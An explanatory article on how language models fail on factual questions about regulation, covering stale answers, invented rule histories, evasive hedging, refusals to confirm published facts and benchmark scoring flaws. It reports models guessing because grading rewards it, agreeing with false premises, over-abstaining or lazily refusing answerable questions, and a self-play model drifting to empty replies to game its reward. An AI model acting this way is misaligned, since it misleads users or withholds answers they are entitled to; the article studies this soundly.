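# How language models fail on factual questions about regulation

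## What makes a question about regulation hard to answer correctly

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a lawyer, a trade association or a government helpline, such as how long they have to report an accident, whether a rule binds them yet, or when it changed. Questions like these usually have a single right answer because they ask for a *regulatory fact*, which is a fact about a rule that an official text settles. It can be the rule's content, its legal status or a date in its history. Many other legal questions have no single right answer, because courts and lawyers disagree about what a provision means.

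### Content, status and history

A provision's content is who must do what, and by when. Status is whether the rule is currently proposed, adopted, in force, applicable, amended or repealed. History is what happened to the rule, and on which dates.

A rule can be final long before it takes effect. The British government made *The Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 3 July 2025 and laid them before Parliament the next day, but they did not come into force until 6 April 2026. Someone who asked about them in December 2025 could have received an accurate account of the duties and still wrongly concluded that they already applied, if the answer didn't say that they had not yet begun. The *Glossary* of legislation.gov.uk, the official website of UK law, calls such a provision "prospective".

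European Union law often separates entry into force from application, so a regulation can be part of the law while many of its duties do not yet apply to anybody. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a staggered timetable, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. So in December 2026 the correct answer to "is the AI Act in force?" was yes, but the answer to "do its high-risk rules apply?" was no. A hasty reader of the amending regulation could get the dates wrong, because its first recital still gives 2 August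 2027 as the date by which all the Act's rules apply.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes that LegalRuleML, a standard for encoding law as data, keeps separate in-force, efficacy and application times. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) adds a distinction from database theory between when a norm has legal effect and when the official system recorded it, which can be a few days later.

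### How these facts differ from trivia

A regulatory fact is narrower than a fact like the capital of Australia, which is the same whoever asks and which thousands of independent sources agree on. One official text determines the answer to a regulatory question, and blog posts, newsletters and training slides that contradict it are wrong, however many there are.

A correct answer also holds for only one jurisdiction, and sometimes for only part of it. If Parliament rewrites a UK-wide provision for Wales alone, legislation.gov.uk keeps two concurrent versions, one for Wales and one for the rest of the UK, so a question about that provision has two right answers.

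The correct answer depends on the period as much as the place, and the relevant date is often not the date of the question. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that, under the principle of non-retroactivity, the version of a law in force at the time of the events generally governs a dispute. There are exceptions, such as when a newer provision fills a gap or better protects the parties' rights. A repealed rule can therefore be the correct answer to a question asked today.

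Even finding the current wording may take work. An amending act is typically a set of editing instructions (replace this number, delete that paragraph) that someone has to apply to the old text. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does this for many acts. Under its *Consolidation methodology*, each merged version carries a start date, usually the date from which the amendment applies or, failing that, the date it entered into force. Language models are unreliable at merging amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test in which they reproduced the merged text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

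Questions about when a law was in force are easy to grade because an examiner can check the dates. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three kinds of question about Chinese statutes: when a given version took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a given version was in force on a given date (yes or no). Google's Gemini-3-Flash, since replaced by newer models, had the highest overall score. With its step-by-step reasoning mode on, it got 86% of the effective dates and 93% of the yes-or-no questions right, but it named the right version only 61% of the time, and no other model did better at that. Without the reasoning mode, its yes-or-no score fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while its version score hardly changed. Plausibly, reasoning helps a model compare dates it can already produce but does little to help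 it name a version it cannot recall.

### Where the answer comes from

This kind of recall depends on training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* stresses that the model encodes the collection's errors and outdated information along with its knowledge, up to a fixed point. This *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. A model that answers *closed-book*, from training alone, cannot reflect an amendment adopted after its cutoff.

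Models can also get facts from before the cutoff wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In the paper's simplified setting, a model that has just finished pre-training should give false answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in its data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the data very often. The commencement date of a minor regulation seems much more like a birthday, since it may appear almost nowhere except in the regulation itself.

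The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which a system fetches documents from the web or a fixed library and gives them to the model before it answers. This can give the model information from after its training cutoff, provided the documents are current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers, though it helped the larger models to be told explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), web search gave unstable gains on questions about amended German statutes.

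### Why training can favour both guessing and caution

After pre-training, developers adjust the model with rewards. Some rewards come from people who compare replies, or from a reward model trained to predict those people's preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that this favours confidence. It reports that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text, and that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training can also amplify agreement with false premises if raters prefer replies that match the user's premise. If a user then writes "given that the deadline is 30 days" and that deadline is wrong, the model is more likely to repeat it.

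Automatic grading encourages models to guess. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should always answer, however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search returns no clear answer, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had already observed.

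If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right. This is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

If a developer sets the penalty for errors too high, the model fails in the opposite way and abstains on questions it could answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction for an error. At the start, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining would score the same on average at a penalty of about 2.3. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% of new problems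 in one run and 3% in another. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The percentages from this one small model shouldn't be applied to law, but the incentive doesn't depend on the subject.

Other work also finds a bias towards abstaining. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that was not penalised for abstaining on answerable questions refused many more of them, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which a fixed reward for abstaining led to so much abstention early on that the model never recovered. Models that search before they answer are also biased towards refusing because it takes one step and searching takes many, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls "lazy refusal".

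Whether models tend to answer or decline varies by model and subject. For example, models asked about British government guidance almost never decline, even when they should.

### One rule, seven replies

Suppose that in 2021 a country's Chemical Storage Regulations began requiring operators to report a spill to the Water Agency within 30 days of finding it. An amendment adopted on 10 June 2025 cut the period to 15 days for spills found on or after 1 January 2026. An operator finds a spill on 2 March 2026 and asks a chatbot how long she has to report it.

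| Kind of reply | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | The definite answer that the official text supports | "15 days, so until 17 March 2026." |
| Ordinary factual error | A definite answer that is wrong about a stable fact, such as a wrong number or name | "15 days. Send the report to the Fire Service." |
| Stale answer | An answer that was right under an earlier version of the rule and is wrong now | "30 days, so until 1 April 2026." |
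| Evasive hedging | A reply so vague or qualified that it does not give the definite answer the question has | "Reporting periods vary and can change. Report promptly and consider taking advice." |
| Refusal to confirm | Declining to affirm, or denying, a fact that an official or reliable source has published | Asked whether the period is now 15 days: "I can't confirm that any such amendment exists." |
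| Fabricated event sequence | An account of steps in a rule's history with invented events, dates or order | "15 days. Parliament rejected the cut in 2023, but a court imposed it in April 2024." |
| Warranted abstention | No answer, where the model lacks what it would need to give one | "I don't know. My training data end in early 2025 and I can't see the current text." |

The operator reports on time if the model answers correctly. An ordinary error leads her to send the report to the wrong office, which is a nuisance and possibly a breach, but she could catch the error by checking any edition of the regulations. A reply of "45 days" would also be an ordinary error, because no version of the rule has ever contained that figure.

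The outdated answer is worse. She files on 1 April, 15 days late, and if she checks first, she may well find an old guidance page that gives the same answer as the chatbot.

Evasive hedging gives a user no false information, but it doesn't give her the reporting deadline either. She may report the same afternoon and come to no harm, pay someone to look up the deadline, or take "promptly" to mean some time this month. Refusal to confirm harms a different user, who already has the right answer. If she read about the amendment in a trade newsletter and only wanted to check it, the refusal gives her a reason to discard correct information.

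The history in the table is fabricated, but the number given with it happens to be right, so this spill causes no trouble, though an earlier one might. If she found a spill in May 2024 and reported it after 25 days, she complied with the law, but the chatbot's account would make it look like a violation. Her consultant might then write to the Water Agency and cite the court ruling, which does not exist.

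After a warranted abstention, she has to spend a few minutes with the official text. Whether abstention is warranted depends on the information available to the model rather than on how it words its reply. The same "I don't know" would be *unwarranted abstention* if the system had just retrieved the amended regulations, or if she had asked about a spill in 2022, for which the training data held a clear answer. A model can also be right to hold back when the question leaves out a fact it needs. If she had not said when she found the spill, the model should have asked. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which models filled such gaps with assumed values, without saying so, 41.1% of the time. It also argues that people without lawyers, who are the most likely to leave out a material fact, are the least able to notice that the answer is wrong.

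These categories are a working scheme, since there is no established taxonomy to borrow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) found several overlapping classifications but no unified framework, and its own category for errors of time combines outdated facts with anachronisms. The boundaries between the categories here are also unclear. Hedging is hard to separate from abstention when a vague reply includes a statement that it contains no answer, and a series of wrong dates amounts to a fabricated history rather than an ordinary error. A single reply can fail in several ways at once. For example, "The period is 30 days, and I can find no record of an amendment, although requirements of this kind vary" gives the operator an outdated answer, denies a published change and hedges.

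## Questions about British government guidance: models that almost never decline

People in Britain who want to know whether they qualify for a benefit, or when a tax return is due, can check gov.uk, the government's website, or ask a chatbot. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested the models behind such chatbots in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, published in February 2026 by the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, and its partners. They put thousands of questions about government guidance to 11 models, and no model declined more than 1.58% of them. Most answers agreed well with gov.uk, but in a minority of cases the models gave answers that hardly agreed with it at all instead of saying that they didn't know. The finding that models rarely decline is fairly solid, but the accuracy scores are less reliable because the scoring can give a long answer credit for repeating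 itself.

### The questions and the expected answers

The researchers scraped 2,781 gov.uk pages in 16 areas, such as benefits, tax, driving and childcare, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from them. The resulting dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 pairs. Each question is written as if by an invented person with a specified age, region, income and level of education, and its wording imitates posts on online forums, mainly Reddit. The researchers told Qwen to ask only about definite information and to answer only from the page, so every question should have an answer on gov.uk.

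The dataset can therefore show whether models decline when they don't know an answer, but not whether they decline when no answer exists. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Dutch test of the latter, with 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer because, for example, the premise is false or a necessary fact is missing.

Qwen wrote the expected answers by summarising gov.uk pages, which are themselves summaries of the rules. One official leaflet, *How to apply for a birth re-registration to add the father's details*, carries a notice that it is not a full statement of the law. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, and the researchers adjusted the instructions in response. Some of the published examples are still poor. In one, a person under 18 asks how to get help with paying an employee's tax refund, and the expected answer is that the money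 typically takes up to 3 weeks "but" can take up to 10 days if she gives her bank details. In another, the question is whether a Welsh council offers pest control, and the expected answer is to ask the council.

Seven of the models answered the 7,355 questions in the first public part of the dataset. Four ChatGPT models answered only a sample of 500 because the researchers had limited access to them. All the models answered closed-book.

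### How an answer gets its score

A small classifier first sorts replies into six types, four of which count as abstention: refusing, disputing the question's premise without answering, setting out opposing views, and being "incapable", which covers admitting ignorance and offering generalities when the user wanted specifics. The other two types, plain answers and answers with a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult an expert, go on to the next step. A reply also counts as an answer if the classifier's confidence that it is an abstention is below 92.5%.

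Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then splits each answer into individual claims. "Register the death within five days at the local register office" might become one claim about the deadline and another about the place. Llama splits the expected answer the same way. It then acts as a *model judge*, a second language model that grades answers against a reference, and checks whether the expected facts support each claim.

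Let *K* be the number of facts in the expected answer, *C* the number of claims in the model's answer, and *S* the number of those claims that the judge accepts as supported. Then:

- precision = *S* / *C*
- recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- verbosity = *C* − *K*

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If an answer makes 12 claims, 8 of them supported, and 10 facts were expected, it has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.8, an F1@K of 0.73 and a verbosity of +2.

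Earlier methods of claim-by-claim checking compare claims with a longer text, such as a Wikipedia article, or with web search results. Majithia and colleagues decided against web searches because only the government's text is authoritative and the web contains outdated and false versions of it. They also avoided using whole gov.uk pages, which are full of conditions ("if you are under 18 …") that the judge would have to apply to each user. They instead compare claims with a short expected answer, so a true claim counts against the model if that answer doesn't include it. The method also can't distinguish outdated answers from invented ones, since neither matches the expected answer.

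### Few abstentions and a long tail of bad answers

These are the results when the models got the question without any sample answers, a set-up known as *zero-shot*.

| Model | Declined | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Surplus claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38% | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
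| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.71% | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.20% | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
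| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

The models decline so rarely that the classifier's own mistakes matter. When the researchers checked it by hand, it had wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, or 0.67%, and eight of the eleven models have a measured rate below that. Over 7,355 questions, that would mean about 49 false alarms. The classifier flagged none of Qwen3-32B's answers, so its error rate must either vary between models or be lower than the check suggests. If the estimate comes from a single mistake in 150 answers, it is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 3.7%. The researchers treat only Kimi K2's rate (about 100 replies) as clearly more than classifier error.

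The classifier can also miss abstentions, and Majithia and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The confidence threshold means that doubtful cases count as answers, and disclaimers are always counted as answers. A reply that the rules vary and the user should speak to an accountant could therefore be counted as an answer. So the study is good evidence that these models seldom refuse outright, but it can't show how often they hedge.

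Rarely declining is a problem when a model doesn't know the answer. The models often did know, but every model's median score is well above its mean, which happens when most scores are high and a few are very low. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's scores lie within a band less than 0.1 wide, and its median is 0.956, but its mean is 0.810. If each of its answers scored either 0.95 or 0, which is a rough simplification, about 15% would have to score 0 to give that mean. The standard deviation would then be 0.34, close to the 0.33 in the table. Real scores are surely more spread out, but it seems likely that about one answer in seven matched almost nothing in the expected answer, while ChatGPT 5.2 declined one question in 500. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives roughly one bad answer in twenty.

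Some of those low scores will come from a garbled expected answer, or from a model that gave different but true information. Even so, the models went badly wrong far more often than they declined, as one would expect from training that rewards guessing. The Open Data Institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice on such questions. That seems right for a benefit claim or a tax deadline, where the user can look up the official page in a few minutes, provided the model doesn't start declining questions it can answer.

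### Why long answers score well

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest mean score and also makes the most surplus claims, which is strange because the measure is supposed to penalize padding. In an illustrative case, a question has 10 expected facts and the answer makes 27 claims, a surplus close to Claude's average. With full recall, an F1@K of 0.87 requires a precision of about 0.77, so the judge must accept about 21 of the 27 claims. But if each of the 10 facts could support only one claim, the highest possible score would be 0.54.

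The 10 facts are an assumption, but other plausible numbers don't solve the problem. With one supported claim per fact and 16.6 surplus claims, a score of 0.87 would need an expected answer with about 57 facts. The expected answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words, which is too short for that many facts.

One fairly innocent explanation is that Llama may have split the model's answer more finely than the reference, so that a single expected fact could support several claims. The researchers found that Llama typically produced two or three more items than human annotators did. They argue that this cancels out because it happens with both the answer and the reference, and that the items rarely overlapped. But they also describe the longest replies, such as Claude's, as containing tables and repeated or loosely related information, and overlap would be most likely there.

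Repeating a supported claim can raise the score under this formula because *S* is the number of supported claims, regardless of which facts they cover. A reply that stated one expected fact ten times would get a perfect score against a reference with ten facts. F1@K doesn't prevent this, although Majithia and colleagues adopted it partly for that purpose. *Core* (2024) had already described the same problem for precision, using a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human. If 11 of the 21 supported claims in the illustrative case were repeats, removing them would leave 10 supported claims out of 16, and the score would fall from about 0.87 to 0.77. The effect may be smaller in practice. When *DnDScore* (2024) removed duplicates, precision scores changed by no more than 2% for most ways of splitting a text and by almost 4% for one. That result is little guide to the effect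 on recall, which repeats can raise to its maximum.

The judge may also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, judging claims one at a time, got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and leaned towards acceptance. An error rate that small could not account for 11 extra claims out of 27, but Llama 3.1 8B is a weaker model and may make more errors.

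Other evidence is more reassuring about the method. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gave three small judges, including Llama 3.1 8B, a trusted reference for each claim, and the three never all accepted the same false claim, though Llama could have accepted false claims that another judge rejected. Majithia and colleagues also report only minor differences between Llama's verdicts and human ones in their own spot checks. The averages don't separate the effects of repeats, finely split facts and leniency, so I can only guess how much each contributes, but some combination of them must be inflating the scores of long answers.

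The same problem affects the study's most surprising result. The researchers ran the test again with three sample questions and answers in the prompt, a *few-shot* set-up meant to show the models the desired style and length. The models still rarely declined to answer, at rates between 0.00% and 1.58%. Six models made fewer surplus claims, and five of them scored lower. The Open Data Institute concluded that models become less accurate when pushed to be concise, and suggested that they then fail to prioritise gov.uk over other sources.

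The other five models made more surplus claims, and four of them scored higher. In the tables the exception is o3, but in the paper's discussion it is ChatGPT 5.2. If a measure gives credit for every supported claim, including repeats, scores will tend to rise and fall with the length of the answer, whether or not the advice improves. Most of the changes were small. The average score across all eleven models went from 0.813 to 0.810. Three of the ChatGPT models improved by about 0.01, which is less than the standard error of a mean over 500 questions with scores this variable.

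A later test, *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the ranking. It gave ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options and the model had to pick exactly the right set, so a longer reply couldn't raise its score. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 45%, behind Gemini 3 Flash with 62% and GPT-5.2 with 68%. CitizenQuery-UK ranked these three in the reverse order by mean score. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93%. *CIVI* covered different countries, used a different format and let the models search the web, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they fit the suspicion that Claude led the British test partly because its answers were longer.

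### Wrong rules and buried ones

The Open Data Institute published a few of the errors, including one about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people who are bringing up someone else's child, usually because both parents have died. In reply to a carer in this position, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote that the allowance was only for the guardian of a child who had died, and that receiving other benefits for the child would make the carer ineligible. In fact, a claimant must qualify for Child Benefit to receive the allowance. Someone who believed the reply would not apply for money they were entitled to.

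Llama 3.1 8B answered that a court order was essential to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Under the rules for England and Wales in *How to apply for a birth re-registration to add the father's details*, parents who never married can go to the register office together, or one can go with a declaration signed by the other. A court order is mainly useful when one parent won't cooperate, and even then an existing parental responsibility agreement can be used instead. The model's answer left out these other options, which could send a parent to court for no reason.

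Two more errors came from Qwen3-32B. It told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. It also gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline when it should have asked about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it files and when. Models also make mistakes about the different parts of the UK outside closed-book tests on synthetic questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the fact-checking charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

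Errors like these are easy to spot in a one-sentence summary but much harder to spot in a reply that makes thirty claims. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots' lengthy replies often buried the key facts or went beyond what government websites contain. Unlike an evasive reply, a verbose one may contain the definite answer, but the user can still miss it among related details, even if everything in the reply is true. Majithia and colleagues didn't test readers, so how often this happens is unknown.

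Claim-by-claim scores are bad at catching the problem because they give every claim the same weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took long answers to 6,733 queries and had a model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. Removing it barely changed the standard precision score, and falsifying it lowered the score by only 5–7%. For example, an answer about the number of planets could give the number as nine and get nearly everything else right. In an illustrative case with 27 claims, getting the most important claim wrong lowers F1@K from 0.875 to 0.851. An answer about Guardian's Allowance could describe the form, the payment and the helpline correctly, get the eligibility rule backwards, and still look like one of the better answers in the table.

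### An assistant limited to official pages

The British government has built its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which retrieves official guidance before it answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), it links to the source pages, tells users when to check them, and does not attempt to give advice, all as safeguards. It draws on more than 80,000 pages and declines questions that have nothing to do with government, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) puts its accuracy at 90%, up from 76% in the earliest tests. About one answer in ten therefore still has something wrong or missing, though the accuracy figure isn't comparable with F1@K.

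Retrieval should help a great deal. When Liu and colleagues gave each model the right official page for the questions it had got wrong, it failed again on fewer than 5% of them. The difficulty is getting models to search. When search was optional, Gemini 3 Flash used it on only 13.5% of questions and answered the rest from memory.

A system that does look things up can still give a correct but unhelpful answer. Which? points out that if a user asks GOV.UK Chat whether they start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, it says no. This is true because tax starts with the next penny, but it could mislead someone who wants to know when deductions will appear in their pay.

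## Evasive hedging: vague replies to questions that have a definite answer

An evasive reply leaves out the answer, unlike GOV.UK Chat's reply about earning £12,570, which was unhelpful but did answer the question. If someone asks when a rule took effect, a chatbot might reply that start dates vary, that transitional periods often apply and that businesses should keep up with developments. All of this is true of almost any rule, so it doesn't tell the person when this one took effect.

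Cautious wording can be appropriate. A model should say when it is unsure, some rules depend on facts about the user, and advice to check the official text does little harm after a full answer. Someone skimming a reply can mistake such caution for evasion, so it helps to have tests that distinguish the two.

### Doubt, condition, disclaimer and evasion

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines an evasive answer as one that does not directly give what the question explicitly asks for, and instead offers a vague description, a generic restatement or partial information. Its example is a question about the year in which a certain English chemist died. A reply that identifies him as William Crookes, a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century, is evasive, while a reply that gives the wrong year is false but not evasive, because it answers the question.

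The definition arose from a problem in training. The researchers trained one copy of a small model to write false answers and another to detect them, and rewarded the first copy more when its falsehoods were harder for the second to detect. The first copy drifted towards refusals and empty replies, which contain nothing false to detect. One of the automatic checks made this easier by counting any reply without the correct answer as false. The researchers then gave refusals and empty replies a score of −1. Without this penalty, 277 of 500 replies were rewarded, compared with 91 in the full version, though the researchers don't report how many of the extra ones were evasive. A benchmark that only searches each reply for the right date has the same weakness, because it marks "1 July 2025" and "dates vary" as equally wrong.

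A question about an effective date in the invented Chemical Storage Regulations can illustrate the definition. The amendment of 10 June 2025 cut the reporting period to 15 days for spills found on or after 1 January 2026. A user asks when the 15-day limit started to apply.

| Reply | Kind | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| "1 January 2026, I think. My training data end in autumn 2025, so check that nobody has postponed it." | Statement of doubt | It gives the date, and the doubt has a specific reason that the official text would settle. |
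| "It depends on your turnover. Above 2 million it was 1 January 2026, and below that it is 1 January 2027." | Legal condition | The official text contains the condition, and the reply gives a date for each case. |
| "It applies to spills found from 1 January 2026. This is general information, not legal advice." | Routine disclaimer | Without the last sentence, the answer would be the same. |
| "Parliament adopted the change in June 2025, and new limits usually follow a transitional period." | Evasion | The reader still has no start date. |

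The first check is whether the reply contains the requested fact. The evasive reply in the table is easy to mistake for an answer because it contains a date, but that is the date Parliament adopted the change, not when the limit took effect. If the reply were reworded slightly to say "The limit took effect in June 2025", it would be a wrong answer instead of an evasive one.

Yang and colleagues' definition of an evasive answer makes no exception for conditions. A grader applying it strictly would call "It depends on your turnover" evasive because it contains no date, so conditional answers also need to be checked against the official text. If the amendment has a turnover threshold, the model was right to mention it but should also give both dates or ask for the user's turnover. If the amendment has no threshold, as in the version first described, the model has added a false condition instead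 of answering.

A real statement of doubt identifies something specific that might be wrong, whereas a disclaimer would fit any legal answer. Doubt is *calibrated* if it matches the model's actual chance of error. Checking this requires many replies, to see whether answers that begin with "I think" are wrong more often than the others.

### No direct measurement

None of these studies measures evasive hedging on regulatory questions alone. The test on gov.uk questions is the closest in subject, but its categories don't separate evasion from other replies.

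A dedicated test would also need a reliable way to label replies, probably a model judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models as judges of, among other things, whether replies to political prompts hedged. The judges reversed a yes-or-no verdict 11.9% of the time when the researchers expressed mild doubt about it, and 54.0% of the time when they falsely claimed that other reviewers all disagreed. The researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure, and benchmarks don't normally challenge a judge's verdicts. On average across all the tasks, small changes that added no information altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A judge may therefore label hedging consistently enough for a benchmark, but its labels on borderline replies seem easy to reverse by pushing back.

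### How much a hedge tells the reader

The nearest evidence is about factual questions in general. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question came in a complete version and in one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the answers right or wrong and sorted them into three levels by their wording. Answers were "hedged" if they used words such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" if they used words such as "definitely". Answers in between, including plain statements, were "qualified".

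Most wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. The models still hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with a measure called AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 would mean that wording separated the two perfectly, and 0.5 would be no better than a coin toss. The result was 0.56. The two hedging rates alone give almost the same figure:

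0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568

It is this low mainly because most pairs tie. In about two thirds of them, neither answer contains a hedge.

The published rates imply about 1,169 answers, of which 518, or 44%, were wrong. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would discard about 200 of them, 128 wrong and 72 right, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of a hedge. But about 390 of the remaining 969 answers, or 40%, were also wrong, so it is a mistake to trust an answer because it has no hedge.

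The incomplete questions also matter for law, because people often leave out which country they are in or when something happened. When the key detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0%. They hedged these wrong guesses about as often as their other wrong answers, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. The legal equivalent would be to give someone in Wales the Scottish deadline without mentioning Scotland.

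The study found little evasion on complete questions. The models declined or asked for clarification only 12 times in 710, and nine of those were on faulty questions that referred to a list of options the models couldn't see. But only two of the 142 questions were about law, the models were told to be accurate and concise, and none of the leading commercial models took part. The coding also misses some vagueness that would matter in a legal answer. For example, "The period is generally 30 days" counts as unhedged, although "generally" could leave an operator unsure whether the period applies to her.

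Even human raters found these labels difficult to apply. Their agreement was at first only 0.498 on the replies that both coded for wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and rescored the replies. The raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and often both made the same mistake. The researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions before the analysis.

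### Corrections that sound like agreement

Hedging can also hide a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models respond when a user states something false while asking for something else. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements from a multiple-choice exam in five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba). One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for search terms on the subject of the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it.

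The direct question showed how often a model could recognise the error, and most models objected less often when the user asked for sources instead. The researchers then used a model judge, which they checked against native speakers, to label individual phrases in the replies as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect objection ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise, or confirmation that the statement was right.

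Across the models and languages, 65.3% of replies to the students and professors contained some objection, but typically fewer than half of those included an explicit refutation. In 29.4% of all replies to these requests, the model both objected and affirmed, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. The affirmation usually came first. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection took up only two or three lines.

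For example, an operator might write that the 15-day limit has applied since June 2025 and ask which guidance to read. The model might call the amendment an important development, add that "the timing is somewhat more nuanced", and list six documents. If she asked for the date directly, the same model might give the correct one, 1 January 2026. A grader could fairly record that the model had challenged the error, but the operator could easily still believe that the limit has applied since June 2025.

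To learn how readers interpret such replies, the researchers recruited 300 people through an online platform. Each read five replies of one kind and rated the accuracy of the user's statement before and after. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After an indirect objection, 28.7% of the English speakers' ratings and 28.6% of the German speakers' described the false statement as inaccurate. After an explicit refutation, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, so most ratings still did not describe the statement as inaccurate.

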